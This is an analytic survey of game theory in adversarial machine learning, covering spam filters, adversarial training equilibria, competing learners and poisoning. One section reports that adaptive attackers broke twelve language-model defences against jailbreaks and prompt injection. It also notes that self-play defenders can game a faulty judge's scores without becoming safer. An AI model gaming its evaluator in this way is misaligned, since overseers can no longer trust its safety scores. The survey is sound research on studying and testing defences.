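For any deterministic classifier, some mixture of classifiers has a provably lower worst-case loss. The learner uses that classifier most of the time and otherwise uses a best response to the optimal attack on it. In experiments, the learner used an adversarially trained network with probability 0.8 and a second network, trained on attacked images, with probability 0.2. On CIFAR-10, the mixture labelled 55% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for the adversarially trained network alone. On unaltered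 images, the mixture scored 80% and the adversarially trained network 83%.

The attacker in this experiment knew the probabilities but not the draw. If it had seen the draw, the mixture's accuracy would have been the weighted average of the two networks' separate accuracies. Pinot and colleagues did not use adversarial training for the second network, and a network trained without it on the original images got every attacked image wrong. If the second network were equally fragile, the mixture would score only about 34%, less than the adversarially trained network alone. The 55% is also an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it. Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee any level of accuracy.

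Pinot and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium exists with randomisation on both sides. Meunier and colleagues, who drop the penalty, proved that min-max and max-min are equal when both sides randomise, for any set of networks, if the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition. An approximate equilibrium always exists, in which neither side can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by changing strategy. An exact one exists if the learner chooses among finitely many networks.

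In Meunier and colleagues' experiments, mixtures of networks beat a single adversarially trained network on attacked CIFAR-10 images by only a little over 1%. Training two networks took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training, and training four took twelve times as long. They ran each set-up only twice and say it is hard to draw precise conclusions.

*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) reduces the problem to a finite table of known attacks and defences. Linear programming can then quickly find the best probabilities for choosing each defence, but they are optimal only against the attacks in the table.

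### A definite network as the leader's choice

Most developers deploy a single network rather than choosing one at random from several. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, therefore fix the network's structure, limit the size of its weights and have the learner move first. They prove that this game always has a Stackelberg equilibrium. For any weights, the attacker has a worst perturbation, because the loss is continuous and the set of allowed perturbations is compact. The worst-case loss is continuous in the weights, which also come from a compact set, so some weights minimize it, and these weights are the solution of adversarial training.

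This doesn't contradict Pinot and colleagues. A learner who moves first can have an optimal network that isn't a best response to the attack it provokes, as with the strictness of 2/3 in the filter game. The proof that an optimal network exists doesn't show that training will find it, and gradient methods can stop at a worse one.

Gao and colleagues also connect the equilibrium to adversarial accuracy, the share of inputs that a network labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. They use the margin loss, which is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one. Their Theorem 4.4 states that the equilibrium network for this loss has the highest adversarial accuracy of all networks with the same structure.

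The proof wrongly assumes that the weights with the lowest average margin loss also produce the fewest errors. Very large margins on some inputs can offset an error on another. Consider a classifier with the score wx + b, where w and b lie between −1 and 1. The data are two positive items at x = 0.9 and one negative item at x = 0.3, and the attacker can move each by up to 0.1. With w = 1 and b = −0.6, the classifier gets all three right under any attack, and its average margin loss is −0.2. The lowest possible average is −0.73, at w = b = 1, where the classifier misclassifies the negative item. The theorem therefore fails even for this simple model, although the existence result still holds.

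Gao and colleagues compare three orders of play on a finite training set. The learner's equilibrium loss is highest when it leads with a single network, lower or equal when both sides choose simultaneously and may randomise, and lower or equal again when the attacker leads with a single attack. In one version of their two-by-two example, the three losses are 0, −1/3 and −1/2. The learner is at a disadvantage as leader because it must choose a single network. If it could commit to probabilities over networks and hide which one it drew, its loss would be the middle value.

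### Training that never settles

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) shows that a game can have a good equilibrium that training fails to reach. The paper treats adversarial training as alternating best responses, in which the attacker finds the worst perturbations for the current model, the learner trains a new model on the altered data, and the process repeats.

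Balcan and colleagues study a linear classifier on data where each feature averages μ in the positive class and −μ in the negative class. Suppose μ is 0.01 and the attacker can shift a feature by 0.02. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts it down for positive items and up for negative ones. The average for positive items is then −0.01, so the retrained classifier gives the feature a negative weight or none. If the weight is negative, the attacker reverses the shift and the average for positive items becomes 0.03, so the weight can't stay negative in the next round. They prove that the weights never converge if there are enough such features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

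In equilibrium, the attacker shifts the feature by only 0.01, which brings both averages to 0. The feature then carries no information about the class on average, so the learner gives it a weight of 0. The classifier is the same in every equilibrium and ignores all features that the attacker can reverse or cancel out.

The learner can find this classifier by leading, which means building the attacker's response into its own objective, as in the Stackelberg email filters. Balcan and colleagues compared this method with alternating training on artificial data with one feature that gives the correct label 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak features like the one above. Alternating training labelled every unaltered item correctly but none of the attacked ones, while the leader's method labelled 70% of each correctly.

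They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones. After ten rounds of five weight updates each, the leader's method scored about 80% on attacked digits and alternating training about 20%. With one update per round, the two methods performed similarly. Practical adversarial training often recomputes the attack after each small update, so it may avoid the worst of this cycling.

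### Leader–follower gradient updates

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If both players update simultaneously, each differentiates its own cost while treating the other's choice as fixed. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, give the leader a different gradient that includes the follower's response. If the follower's best response to w is r(w), the leader uses the total derivative

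∂(leader's cost)/∂w + ∂(leader's cost)/∂r · dr/dw.

In the filter game with k = 1, the ordinary derivative of the learner's cost is d − a. The total derivative also includes the attacker's response: volume falls by 1 per unit of strictness, and the learner's cost rises by 1 − d per unit of volume, which gives d − a − (1 − d). At the Nash equilibrium, where strictness and volume are both 1/2, the ordinary derivative is 0 and the total derivative is −1/2. Small simultaneous updates settle at this equilibrium, while a learner using the total derivative raises its strictness until it reaches 2/3.

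Fiez and colleagues use these derivatives to define equilibria that one can check locally. At a differential Nash equilibrium, each player's own first derivative is zero and its second derivative is positive, so no player can gain by making a small change alone. At a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader's total derivatives meet the same conditions, and the follower is at a local best response. Under either definition, a player might still do better with a large change.

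In a zero-sum game the extra term vanishes if the attacker is exactly at its best response. The attacker has already made the loss as large as possible, so a tiny change in the attack has no first-order effect on it. Adversarial training that finds the worst perturbation before each small update therefore already follows the leader's gradient. The extra term matters when the attacker is still catching up, and the two kinds of equilibrium can also differ in their second derivatives. Suppose the learner picks u to minimise, and the attacker picks v to maximise,

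L = −u²/2 + 2uv − v²/2.

The attacker's best response is v = 2u, which makes the loss 3u²/2, so a learner who moves first picks u = 0. But if the attacker stayed at v = 0, the loss would be −u²/2, and the learner could lower it by moving away from u = 0. So (0, 0) is a Stackelberg equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

If both players update simultaneously in very small steps and at equal speeds, they circle (0, 0) without getting closer. They converge to it if the attacker learns faster and move away if the attacker learns more slowly. If the learner uses the total derivative, its gradient is 3u regardless of v, so u moves straight toward 0. When the follower also learns by gradient steps, Fiez and colleagues' algorithm makes the leader learn more slowly, which gives the follower time to stay close to its best response.

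In zero-sum games, the leader–follower updates provably have no stable resting points other than differential Stackelberg equilibria. The guarantee is local, so it applies only if training starts close enough to such a point. In tests on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data and another tries to distinguish it from real data, the leader's update prevented the cycling that often occurs in simultaneous training. Simultaneous updates also sometimes reached Stackelberg equilibria that were not Nash equilibria, and the networks performed well there.

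### Adaptive attackers and language models

Testing a defence also involves an order of moves. If the tester uses a fixed list of attacks that predates the defence, the attacker has in effect moved first. In the example with two classifiers, testing B only against a push to the left gives a loss of 0, but an attacker who knows the learner uses B can cause a loss of 1.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that most evaluations of language model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections have this flaw. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, and prompt injections are instructions hidden in material that the model processes. The researchers used attackers that adapt their search to each defence, ranging from people to algorithms built on language models. These attackers fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences with varied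 mechanisms. The paper considers evaluation of such defences worse than that of image classifiers and similar systems a decade earlier.

A successful attack proves that a defence has a weakness, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker didn't search hard enough. The paper therefore recommends including human attackers, although this makes testing harder. Developers don't always test against attackers who know the defence. For example, *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), which tests language models that grade other models' answers, leaves out attackers who know the deployed defence and those who adapt during a conversation. It acknowledges that knowledge of the defence is especially relevant when defences stay fixed.

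Developers can also train a model against an attacker that adapts. In attacker–defender self-play, one language model (the attacker) writes prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, another (the defender) answers them, and a judge, often a third model, scores the result. Both the attacker and the defender learn from the score. Bose and colleagues similarly trained an attack generator and an image classifier against each other. The generator's attacks worked better than earlier methods against classifiers it had never encountered, with average relative improvements of 29.9% for undefended classifiers and 47.2% for robust ones. These results are evidence that joint training produces strong attacks, but not that it produces a safe defender.

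If self-play reached an equilibrium of the zero-sum game, the defender would have the lowest possible worst-case loss against attacks the attacker model can produce. But language models are neural networks of a fixed size, so the theorems that guarantee an equilibrium without randomization don't apply, and training may cycle. In the two-classifier game, a learner that always responds to the latest attack alternates between A and B. Whenever training stops, the learner has the best response to the last attack but a loss of 1 against the next. Training against a collection of earlier attackers can reduce this problem by keeping the defender from forgetting old attacks, but it doesn't prepare the defender for attacks that none of those attackers found.

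Scoring errors can also misdirect the training of both models. If the judge classifies harmful answers as safe, the defender can improve its score without becoming safer, and the attacker isn't rewarded for finding prompts that elicit those answers. A developer who releases the trained defender then becomes the leader in a new game, against attackers who can study that model and aren't limited to what the training attacker learned. A fair test therefore needs a new attacker that adapts to the finished model, and a check of harm that doesn't depend on the judge used in training.

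## Cournot and Bertrand competition, and several learners at once

Cournot's and Bertrand's models describe a duopoly, a market with two sellers. Both are simultaneous-move games, so they add no new order of moves to the prediction game. In Cournot's model, the firms choose quantities, and the price adjusts until buyers take everything on offer. In Bertrand's, the firms choose prices, and buyers decide how much to buy and from whom. The models are useful because they show how one player's choice changes what another wants to do, and what happens when players on the same side compete.

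### One market, different outcomes

In a classroom game, MobLab and Harvard Business Impact's *Stackelberg Competition*, two airlines choose how many flights to schedule on a new route. If they schedule Q flights in total, each flight sells for 150 − Q, and each costs 30 to run. An airline that schedules q₁ flights while its rival schedules q₂ earns

(120 − q₁ − q₂) · q₁.

For a fixed q₂, the derivative with respect to q₁ is 120 − 2q₁ − q₂, which is zero at

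q₁ = 60 − q₂/2.

The rival's best response has the same form, and both equations hold only when each airline schedules 40 flights. The price is then 70 and each airline earns 1,600. If they agreed to schedule 30 flights each, they would each earn 1,800, but either could earn more by raising its own number to 45 while the other stayed at 30, so the agreement isn't an equilibrium.

If the airlines choose prices instead, and passengers don't care which one they fly with, the profit disappears. Suppose both charge 70. An airline that drops its price to 69 gets every passenger, sells 81 flights and earns 3,159. The other airline then has the same reason to undercut it, and the incentive disappears only when both charge 30, the cost of a flight. Two firms are therefore enough to bring the price down to cost in Bertrand's model, whereas in Cournot's the price falls towards cost gradually as more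 firms enter (three airlines would charge 60, and eleven would charge 40). Bertrand's result assumes that the firms compete only once. Firms or pricing algorithms that meet repeatedly may be able to keep prices higher.

A Stackelberg leader in quantities knows that its rival will schedule 60 − q₁/2 flights. Its profit is therefore (60 − q₁/2) · q₁. This is highest at q₁ = 60, and the follower then schedules 30 flights.

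| | Flights | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot | 40 and 40 | 70 | 1,600 and 1,600 |
| Bertrand | 60 and 60 | 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Stackelberg in quantities | 60 and 30 | 60 | 1,800 and 900 |

As in the filter game, the leader would like to revise its choice afterwards. Once the follower has settled on 30 flights, the leader could raise its profit to 2,025 by cutting back from 60 to 45. A follower who expected this would schedule more than 30. According to MobLab and Harvard Business Impact, students in the leader's role usually start near 40 and move towards 60 only after a few rounds.

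Hill, in *Mankiw 9th Edn Chapter 17*, criticises a standard economics textbook for presenting Cournot's solution as the equilibrium of a market with few sellers, when Bertrand reached a different equilibrium by having the same sellers choose prices. Kreps and Scheinkman (1983), in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*, showed that Bertrand's result also requires firms to produce after they know how much buyers want. In their game, the firms first choose simultaneously how much to produce. Each then learns the other's amount, and they choose prices. Under mild assumptions about demand, the only equilibrium outcome is Cournot's.

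The airline market shows why. Suppose each airline has scheduled 40 flights and can't add more. At a price of 70, both sell out. An airline that charges less attracts passengers it has no room for. An airline that raises its price to p sells 110 − p flights, if its rival's flights go to the passengers who value them most. Raising the price from 70 to 75 therefore cuts its revenue from 2,800 to 2,625, so neither airline wants to change its price.

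*On the relationship between quantity precommitment and Cournot games*, by Farahat, Huh and Li, extends part of this result to firms whose products differ. Under certain conditions, every equilibrium of the two-stage game is also a Cournot equilibrium. But the capacity limit has to be strict. If firms can exceed it at an extra cost per unit, equilibrium prices can fall from Cournot's level towards Bertrand's as that cost shrinks. So Bertrand's model isn't the right one just because firms post prices.

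### Substitutes and complements

In Cournot's model, each extra flight by one airline makes the other want to schedule half a flight fewer. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983; revised version published 1985) calls choices strategic substitutes when more from one player makes the other want less. Choices are strategic complements when more from one player makes the other want more. Prices are often complements, because a firm can profitably charge more when its rival does.

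Take two firms whose products differ enough that a small price difference doesn't move every customer. At prices p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells 12 − 2p₁ + p₂ units, the second sells 12 − 2p₂ + p₁, and neither has any costs. The first firm's profit is p₁(12 − 2p₁ + p₂), so its best response is

p₁ = 3 + p₂/4.

When the firms choose simultaneously, both charge 4, sell 8 units and earn 32. If the first firm leads, it can replace p₂ with 3 + p₁/4, which makes its profit p₁(15 − 1.75p₁). Its best price is about 4.29, and the follower charges about 4.07. The leader earns about 32.1 and the follower about 33.2.

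Both firms gain when one sets its price first, but the follower gains more. The leader raises its price so that the follower will raise its own, and the follower still charges slightly less and wins some of the leader's customers. When firms choose quantities instead, the follower is worse off. If the leader schedules 60 flights, its rival cuts back to 30, and the rival's profit falls from 1,600 to 900.

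Esther Gal-Or proved the general version in 1985 for two identical players. The player who moves first earns more than the one who moves second if their best responses slope downwards, and less if they slope upwards. Even when the second player earns more, leading is no worse than choosing simultaneously. In the price game, the leader still earns slightly more than 32, but the follower earns more than the leader.

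The slope also affects decisions that firms make before they compete. Suppose an airline makes a visible investment that lowers its cost per flight from 30 to 24 before it and its rival choose quantities. It then schedules 44 flights, and its rival cuts back from 40 to 38, which raises the benefit of the investment. In a market where firms set prices, a firm with lower costs charges less and its rival responds by lowering its own price, which reduces the benefit. Bulow and colleagues therefore find that firms have a strategic reason to underinvest in fixed costs when their choices are complements. The same reversal occurs in trade policy, where an export subsidy can help domestic firms if choices are substitutes, but an export tax is better if they are complements.

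### What carries over to learner and attacker

In the filter game, the learner's best response slopes up (d = a) and the attacker's slopes down (a = 1 − d). The choices are therefore complements for the learner and substitutes for the attacker. Gal-Or's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes identical players.

The reasoning behind it still works. The leader moves in the direction that gets the follower to change its choice the way the leader wants, and that move can help or hurt the follower.

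| Game | What the leader wants from the follower | What the leader does | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | fewer flights | schedules 60 instead of 40 | falls from 1,600 to 900 |
| Prices | a higher price | charges 4.29 instead of 4 | rises from 32 to 33.2 |
| Filter game, learner leads | less spam | blocks 2/3 instead of 1/2 | falls from 1/8 to 1/18 |

An attacker who led would send less than in the simultaneous game, because a larger volume provokes a stricter filter.

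In a game between a learner and an attacker, one can ask whether a given player does better as leader, as follower or in the simultaneous game. Comparing the leader's payoff with the follower's makes little sense, because a spammer's income and a provider's losses measure different things. That comparison works for two airlines, which earn the same kind of profit and could swap roles. Bertrand's price war doesn't carry over either, because it happens when a slightly lower price wins the rival's customers, and a provider and a spammer have no customers to take from each other.

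Rival email providers do, and they may also share the same attacker. So the market models apply more directly to competition among learners.

### Can all learners count as one?

The filter game can test whether Brückner loses anything by merging all providers into one learner. Suppose there are n providers of equal size, and the attacker sends the same campaign to all of them at volume a. If their average strictness is d̄, the attacker earns a(1 − d̄) − a²/2, so its best volume is 1 − d̄. Provider i has the usual cost per customer, a(1 − dᵢ) + dᵢ²/2.

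If everyone chooses simultaneously, the merger makes no difference. Each provider takes the volume as given and sets dᵢ = a, so strictness and volume are both 1/2, however many providers there are.

The merger does matter if the providers move first. When one provider raises its strictness by a small amount, the average rises by only 1/n of that amount. The provider still pays the full cost in wrongly blocked mail, while all providers share the benefit of a smaller campaign. Setting the derivative of its cost to zero, with all providers equally strict in equilibrium, gives

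d = (n + 1)/(2n + 1).

| Providers | Strictness | Volume | Cost per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.340 |
| 5 | 0.545 | 0.455 | 0.355 |
| 100 | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.374 |

With many providers, the leader's advantage almost disappears, even though the attacker sees every filter. Each of n providers has the same incentive as a lone provider whom the attacker observes with probability 1/n. The providers' choices are strategic substitutes. With two providers, the best response is dᵢ = 0.75 − dⱼ/4, so each relaxes its filter if the other becomes stricter. All the providers would do better if they could jointly commit to d = 2/3.

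The result changes if the attacker sends its whole campaign to whichever of two providers has the more lenient filter. If both have a strictness of 0.6, either can escape all the spam by moving to 0.61. Each therefore tries to be slightly stricter than the other, much as Bertrand's sellers undercut each other. At about 0.82, escaping the spam means wrongly blocking so much mail that a provider would rather accept the spam and fall back to 2/3. The other can then relax to just above 2/3, and the cycle repeats. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, and the filters are at least as strict as a lone provider's throughout the cycle.

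Merging the providers can thus overstate or understate how strict they will be, depending on how the attacker chooses its targets. Merging them is safest when the players choose simultaneously or each provider faces its own attacker.

Brückner defends merging the senders by arguing that they all want their mail delivered, honest or not. But in the filter game, more spam leads to a stricter filter, which blocks more honest mail. Spammers therefore harm honest senders even though both want their mail delivered. A merged sender would take this harm into account when choosing how much spam to send, which a real spammer has no reason to do.

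### Several learners and one attack

Spammers and malware authors often write generic templates or programs meant to work against many organisations. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (Tong, Yu and colleagues, 2018) models this situation for linear regression, where the learner predicts a number such as a quality score. In its game, n learners choose their models simultaneously, then an attacker sees all the models and alters the data once for everyone. The learners play a Nash game with each other and a Stackelberg game with the attacker.

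Let the rows of X contain the features of the original items, y their true values and z the values the attacker wants the learners to predict. Learner i chooses weights θᵢ, and the attacker chooses altered features X′. A test item is malicious with probability β. The costs are

learner i's cost = β · ‖X′θᵢ − y‖² + (1 − β) · ‖Xθᵢ − y‖²

attacker's cost = Σᵢ ‖X′θᵢ − z‖² + λ · ‖X′ − X‖²,

where λ sets the price of altering the data. For any set of models, the attacker has exactly one best response, and a formula gives it directly. With a single feature x, the formula is

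x′ = (λx + z · Σᵢθᵢ)/(λ + Σᵢθᵢ²).

Suppose the feature x is 2, the attacker's target is 5, λ = 1 and every learner has a weight of 1. Against one learner, the attacker raises the feature to 3.5. Against two, the attacker raises it to 4, because the same alteration now misleads both.

Each learner can substitute the formula for the attacker's response into its own cost function, which then depends only on the learners' weights. Tong and colleagues prove that a set of models is an equilibrium of the original game exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of the resulting simultaneous game among the learners. A single Stackelberg leader makes the same substitution, but here each learner must also anticipate the other learners.

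The resulting costs contain the inverse of a matrix that depends on everyone's weights, which makes them hard to work with. Tong and colleagues replace them with simpler ones:

‖Xθᵢ − y‖² + κ · Σⱼ(θⱼᵀθᵢ)², with κ = β · ‖z − y‖²/λ².

The sum includes the learner's own weights, so the new term penalises large weights, and it also penalises weights that resemble those of other learners. Using Rosen's theorem, they show that the simplified game has exactly one equilibrium, in which all learners choose the same model. Each can compute it alone by minimising

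‖Xθ − y‖² + κ · (n + 1)/2 · (θᵀθ)².

This is a convex problem, and adding learners doesn't make it harder to solve. The penalty increases with n because the attacker has more to gain from altering the data, but it increases more slowly than it would if the learners cooperated. If they agreed on a common model that minimised their total simplified cost, the factor (n + 1)/2 would become n, which for five learners is 5 instead of 3. Without cooperation, each learner ignores the effect of its weights on the others' costs, just as each provider in the filter game ignores the spam it could spare its rivals.

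The simplified game may not be close to the original one. Its derivation replaces the squared length of a sum of two vectors with the sum of their squared lengths, which can be too small if the vectors point in similar directions. For example, with one learner of weight 1, one item with feature 0.5, true value 0 and target 1, and λ = 10, the attack raises the prediction to about 0.545 and the squared error to about 0.298, above the supposed upper bound of 0.26. The final bound on the learners' costs still holds because it includes a constant that can be as large as necessary, but for the same reason it doesn't show how far the simplified equilibrium is from the true one.

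The experiments are therefore the better evidence that the method works. Tong and colleagues simulated five learners on three datasets, each split evenly between training and testing:

| Dataset | Items | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Red wine quality, scored from 0 to 10 | 1,599 | raise every score by about 4 points, up to 10 |
| Boston house prices | 506 | raise every price by two standard deviations |
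| PDF files, scored from 0 to 10 for likely malice | 6,000, half of them malicious | lower malicious files' scores by about 5 points |

They compared the equilibrium model with ordinary linear regression and with lasso and ridge regression, which penalise large weights. When the learners knew β, λ and z, the equilibrium model had clearly lower errors under attack. On the wine data, averaged over 50 runs, it was still more accurate than the others when the learners misjudged the attacker. On the house prices, it did at least as well as the others except when there was no attack, and on the PDF files without an attack, lasso did better. Learners who overestimated the attacker usually did better than those who underestimated it, so Tong and colleagues recommend erring on the side of a strong attacker.

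The simulated attacker responded exactly as the model assumes, and none of the three baselines anticipated an attack. The experiments show that anticipating the attack helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from modelling several learners, because they don't include a learner that anticipates the attack but ignores the other learners.

### Firms that compete through predictions

Learners in Tong and colleagues' game affect each other only through the attacker. Firms that sell predictions also compete for customers. In *Competing Prediction Algorithms*, Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018) study this competition without an attacker. Each user has features x, a taste y and a tolerance t, and a firm's prediction satisfies the user if it is within t of y. If several firms satisfy the same user, the user picks one of them at random. Each firm tries to get as many users as possible.

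Such a firm may deliberately predict less accurately than it could. Suppose 60 of 100 readers want sports and 40 want politics, and two news sites must each choose one topic to recommend to everyone. If both recommend sports, they split the sports readers and get 30 each. A site that switches to politics gets 40, although its recommendation is now wrong for most readers.

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that this game has an equilibrium without randomisation on any sample of users, and that firms reach one if they keep switching to models that raise their own payoffs. To see why, give each user who is satisfied with k firms a score of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, and add up the scores. When a firm changes its model, the total changes by exactly as much as that firm's number of users does. Every improvement by a firm therefore raises the total, and the improvements must end because a finite sample allows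 only finitely many patterns of satisfied users. In the news example, the total is 60 × 1.5 = 90 when both sites recommend sports and 100 when they recommend different topics.

The firms see only a sample, but if it is large enough and the models aren't too flexible, an equilibrium for the sample is, with high probability, also an approximate equilibrium for the whole population. *Regression Equilibrium* (2019), an improved version of the same work, keeps these results. They contrast with the filter game, in which repeatedly switching to a best response can cycle forever.

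Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, apply the model to classification. They show that a firm can find its best response with ordinary training methods by giving each example the weight

1/(1 + number of other firms that classify it correctly).

A customer that one rival already serves counts half as much as a customer nobody serves. A firm can work out these weights from the number of r

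ivals' models that are right about each example, without seeing the models themselves.

When two firms can use the same models, neither can have more than twice the other's market share in equilibrium, because the smaller firm could copy the larger one's model and gain by taking half of its customers. In Einav and Rosenfeld's experiments, firms started with the most accurate model and then took turns responding to each other. With two firms, the one that moved second usually ended up with a larger share, by an average of 3.6 percentage points and a median of 4.8. With three or more, the first to move usually did best. In one market with three firms, the first took 36% of customers with a model that was right less than half the time, because it was the only firm to serve 28.5% of customers.

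The second-mover advantage between two firms differs from the kind Gal-Or described, because it arises only when the first mover doesn't look ahead. In the news example, both sites start with sports. The first to respond switches to politics and gets 40 readers, while the other stays with sports and gets 60. The first site does worse because it considers only its rival's current choice. A Stackelberg leader would commit to sports and leave politics to the follower.

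Competition also increased the share of customers whom at least one firm classified correctly. On COMPAS-arrest, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will be arrested again, this share rose from its starting point by 28% with two firms and 50% with six. On Adult, which concerns people's incomes, it rose by 17% and 23%. This measure of welfare is generous because it assumes that customers can tell which firm is right about them. If one firm labels everyone positive and another labels everyone negative, one of them is right about each customer, so the measure reaches its maximum of 1 even though neither prediction is useful. Similarly, when Einav and Rosenfeld restricted two firms to two features, the measure reached 1, compared with 0.84 when the firms used all the features.

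This assumption is particularly doubtful for spam filters, since a customer can't choose a different provider for each message. Einav and Rosenfeld suggest it may stand in for slower processes such as reputation. Even so, competition for customers gives firms a reason to use different models, while the simplified game of Tong and colleagues ends with identical ones. A generic attack should be less effective against a varied set of filters, but neither game combines such an attack with competition for customers.

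### Sharing data with a rival

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, solve the same problem under both Cournot and Bertrand competition. Two firms, for example taxi companies, train models that lower their costs. With n data points, a firm's expected cost per unit is

a + b/n^β,

where a is the cost with a perfect model, b is how much data can save, and β is higher for easier learning tasks. (These letters have nothing to do with the filter game's volume or with the β of Tong and colleagues.) The firms can pool all their data, but doing so also lowers the rival's costs. They share only if both expect a higher profit.

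The parameter γ measures how similar their products are, with values near 1 for nearly identical ones. If firm i has nᵢ data points and its rival has nⱼ, firm i gains from sharing under Cournot competition if

(2 − γ) · (nᵢ^−β − (nᵢ + nⱼ)^−β) > γ · (nⱼ^−β − nᵢ^−β).

The left side represents the firm's own savings from more data, and the right side the cost advantage that a firm with more data gives up. Under Bertrand competition, the factor 2 − γ becomes 2 − γ − γ², which is smaller for positive γ, so the same savings are less likely to make up for the lost advantage.

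The firm with less data always gains from sharing, so the decision depends on the larger one. It agrees only if the smaller firm would bring a large enough share of the combined data. For β = 1, the two conditions give these minimum shares:

| Similarity γ | Cournot | Bertrand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 47% |
| approaching 1 | 41% | 50% |

Whether firms compete on quantities or prices hardly affects data sharing when their products are fairly different, but it matters a great deal when the products are nearly identical. At γ = 0.9, firms that hold 55% and 45% of the data would share it if they compete on quantities but not if they compete on prices. Under Bertrand competition, the share of the data that the smaller firm must hold for sharing to occur approaches half as γ approaches 1, so only firms with almost equal amounts of data would share.

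Tsoy and Konstantinov also prove that, under both Cournot and Bertrand competition, firms are more likely to share data when their products are less similar or the learning task is harder. Firms always gain from sharing if their products are unrelated (γ = 0) or complementary (γ < 0). The paper studies partial sharing only under Cournot competition, where the smaller firm shares all its data and a much larger one shares very little in return.

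Email providers deciding whether to exchange spam samples can usually add customers quickly, so the capacity argument of Kreps and Scheinkman offers little support for applying Cournot's model to them. Bertrand's model is the more natural choice, and it predicts less sharing. But the firms in Tsoy and Konstantinov's model have no common attacker. If spammers send the same campaign to everyone, a better filter at a rival also reduces the spam that reaches a provider's own customers, which is another reason to share. If spammers move to the weakest filter, helping a rival increases the spam sent to the provider's own customers.

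## The attacker moves first, and who chooses the order

In Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg filters, the learner moves first. The attacker moves first when it has to fix its data before the learner picks a model.

In data poisoning, for example, the learner trains on messages that the attacker has already altered. Handina and Mazumdar (2024), in *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments*, therefore count poisoning among the games in which the learner follows. If w(e) is the model that the learner fits to data with alteration e, the attacker solves

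minimise over e: attacker's cost(w(e), e).

This is again a bilevel problem, but the inner problem is now training the model, so the attacker has to predict how training will turn out and the learner only has to train.

Wei Liu and Sanjay Chawla proposed an early model with this order in 2009, with a spammer as the leader and the classifier as the follower. Hossain, Tavakkoli and Sengupta (2022), in *A Game Theoretical vulnerability analysis of Adversarial Attack*, use the same order for a classifier that reads CAPTCHA images. The attacker alters the images in one of two ways, and the classifier retrains on the altered images if its accuracy is too low. They also call this game simultaneous, although the classifier retrains after the attack.

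### Mail that arrives before the filter

Brückner studies a learner that sees the new data, without labels, before fitting its model. In his example, an email provider receives mail overnight. It has to decide at once whether to block a sender's address, but it can wait to classify the content of accepted messages until customers fetch them in the morning. It can therefore fit its filter after the attack has arrived.

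The attacker has already chosen, so the learner faces a statistical problem. Brückner assumes that recipients, not senders, decide what counts as spam, so he concludes that a message with features x is as likely to be spam in the new mail as in the old. Only the frequency of each x changes, which statisticians call covariate shift.

The learner can correct for the shift by giving each old message the weight

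κ(x) = frequency of x in new mail / frequency of x in old mail.

Suppose messages with a certain pattern of words make up 10% of the old mail and 30% of the new. Each old message with that pattern then counts three times. When all old messages are weighted this way, their average weighted loss equals the average loss on new mail.

Estimating these frequencies directly is impractical with hundreds of thousands of features. Brückner instead trains a second model to tell old messages from new ones. If q(x) is the probability that a message with features x is old, the weight is proportional to

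1/q(x) − 1.

In the example, with equal amounts of old and new mail, a quarter of the messages with the pattern are old. So q is 0.25 and the weight is again 3.

Brückner's integrated method fits the filter and the second model in one optimisation problem. This problem is generally not convex, so the search may stop at a local optimum. His two-stage method first fits the second model and computes the weights, then trains the filter on the weighted messages. This method is a convex approximation of the integrated one and works with almost any standard classifier. Brückner thinks it may be more useful in practice.

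On email, however, the methods that correct for covariate shift all did barely better than ordinary methods that ignore it. Brückner investigated why and concluded that spam filtering may not meet some of the methods' requirements.

Two requirements look doubtful for spam. First, every kind of message in the new mail must have had some chance of appearing in the old mail, because the learner can't put weight on examples it doesn't have. A spammer who invents a new disguise violates this. Second, messages with the same features must be as likely to be spam as before. If spammers fill their messages with the vocabulary of business letters, the share of spam among messages with those words might rise from 5% to 40%. The correction would then give extra weight to old messages whose labels have become misleading. The attacker in Brückner's other games causes this second problem, because it changes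 the features of spam but not the labels.

### The objection to attacker-led models

Brückner and Scheffer objected to models in which the attacker leads, because the attacker then discloses how the future data will differ before the learner commits to a model. The learner only has to solve a simple optimisation problem on the changed data, which in their view contradicts the intuition behind adversarial learning. Brückner later added that these models fall between a covariate shift problem, in which the learner can react to the new data, and a simultaneous game, in which it can't and the attacker doesn't know the filter either.

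Spammers reveal their new disguises only when they send the messages, but with overnight mail the learner sees those messages in time to respond. A poisoner also has to act before training starts. But the learner's problem is simple only if the learner sees how the attacker changed the data. A provider with a night's unlabelled mail sees the result of the change without knowing which messages are spam, and Brückner's own experiments suggest that such mail isn't easy to use.

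The objection also suggests that an attacker would be foolish to lead. In the filter game, leading is the attacker's best option.

### The filter game with the attacker leading

The learner's best response to a volume a is d = a, with k = 1. An attacker who leads can count on this, so its profit is

a(1 − a) − a²/2 = a − 3a²/2.

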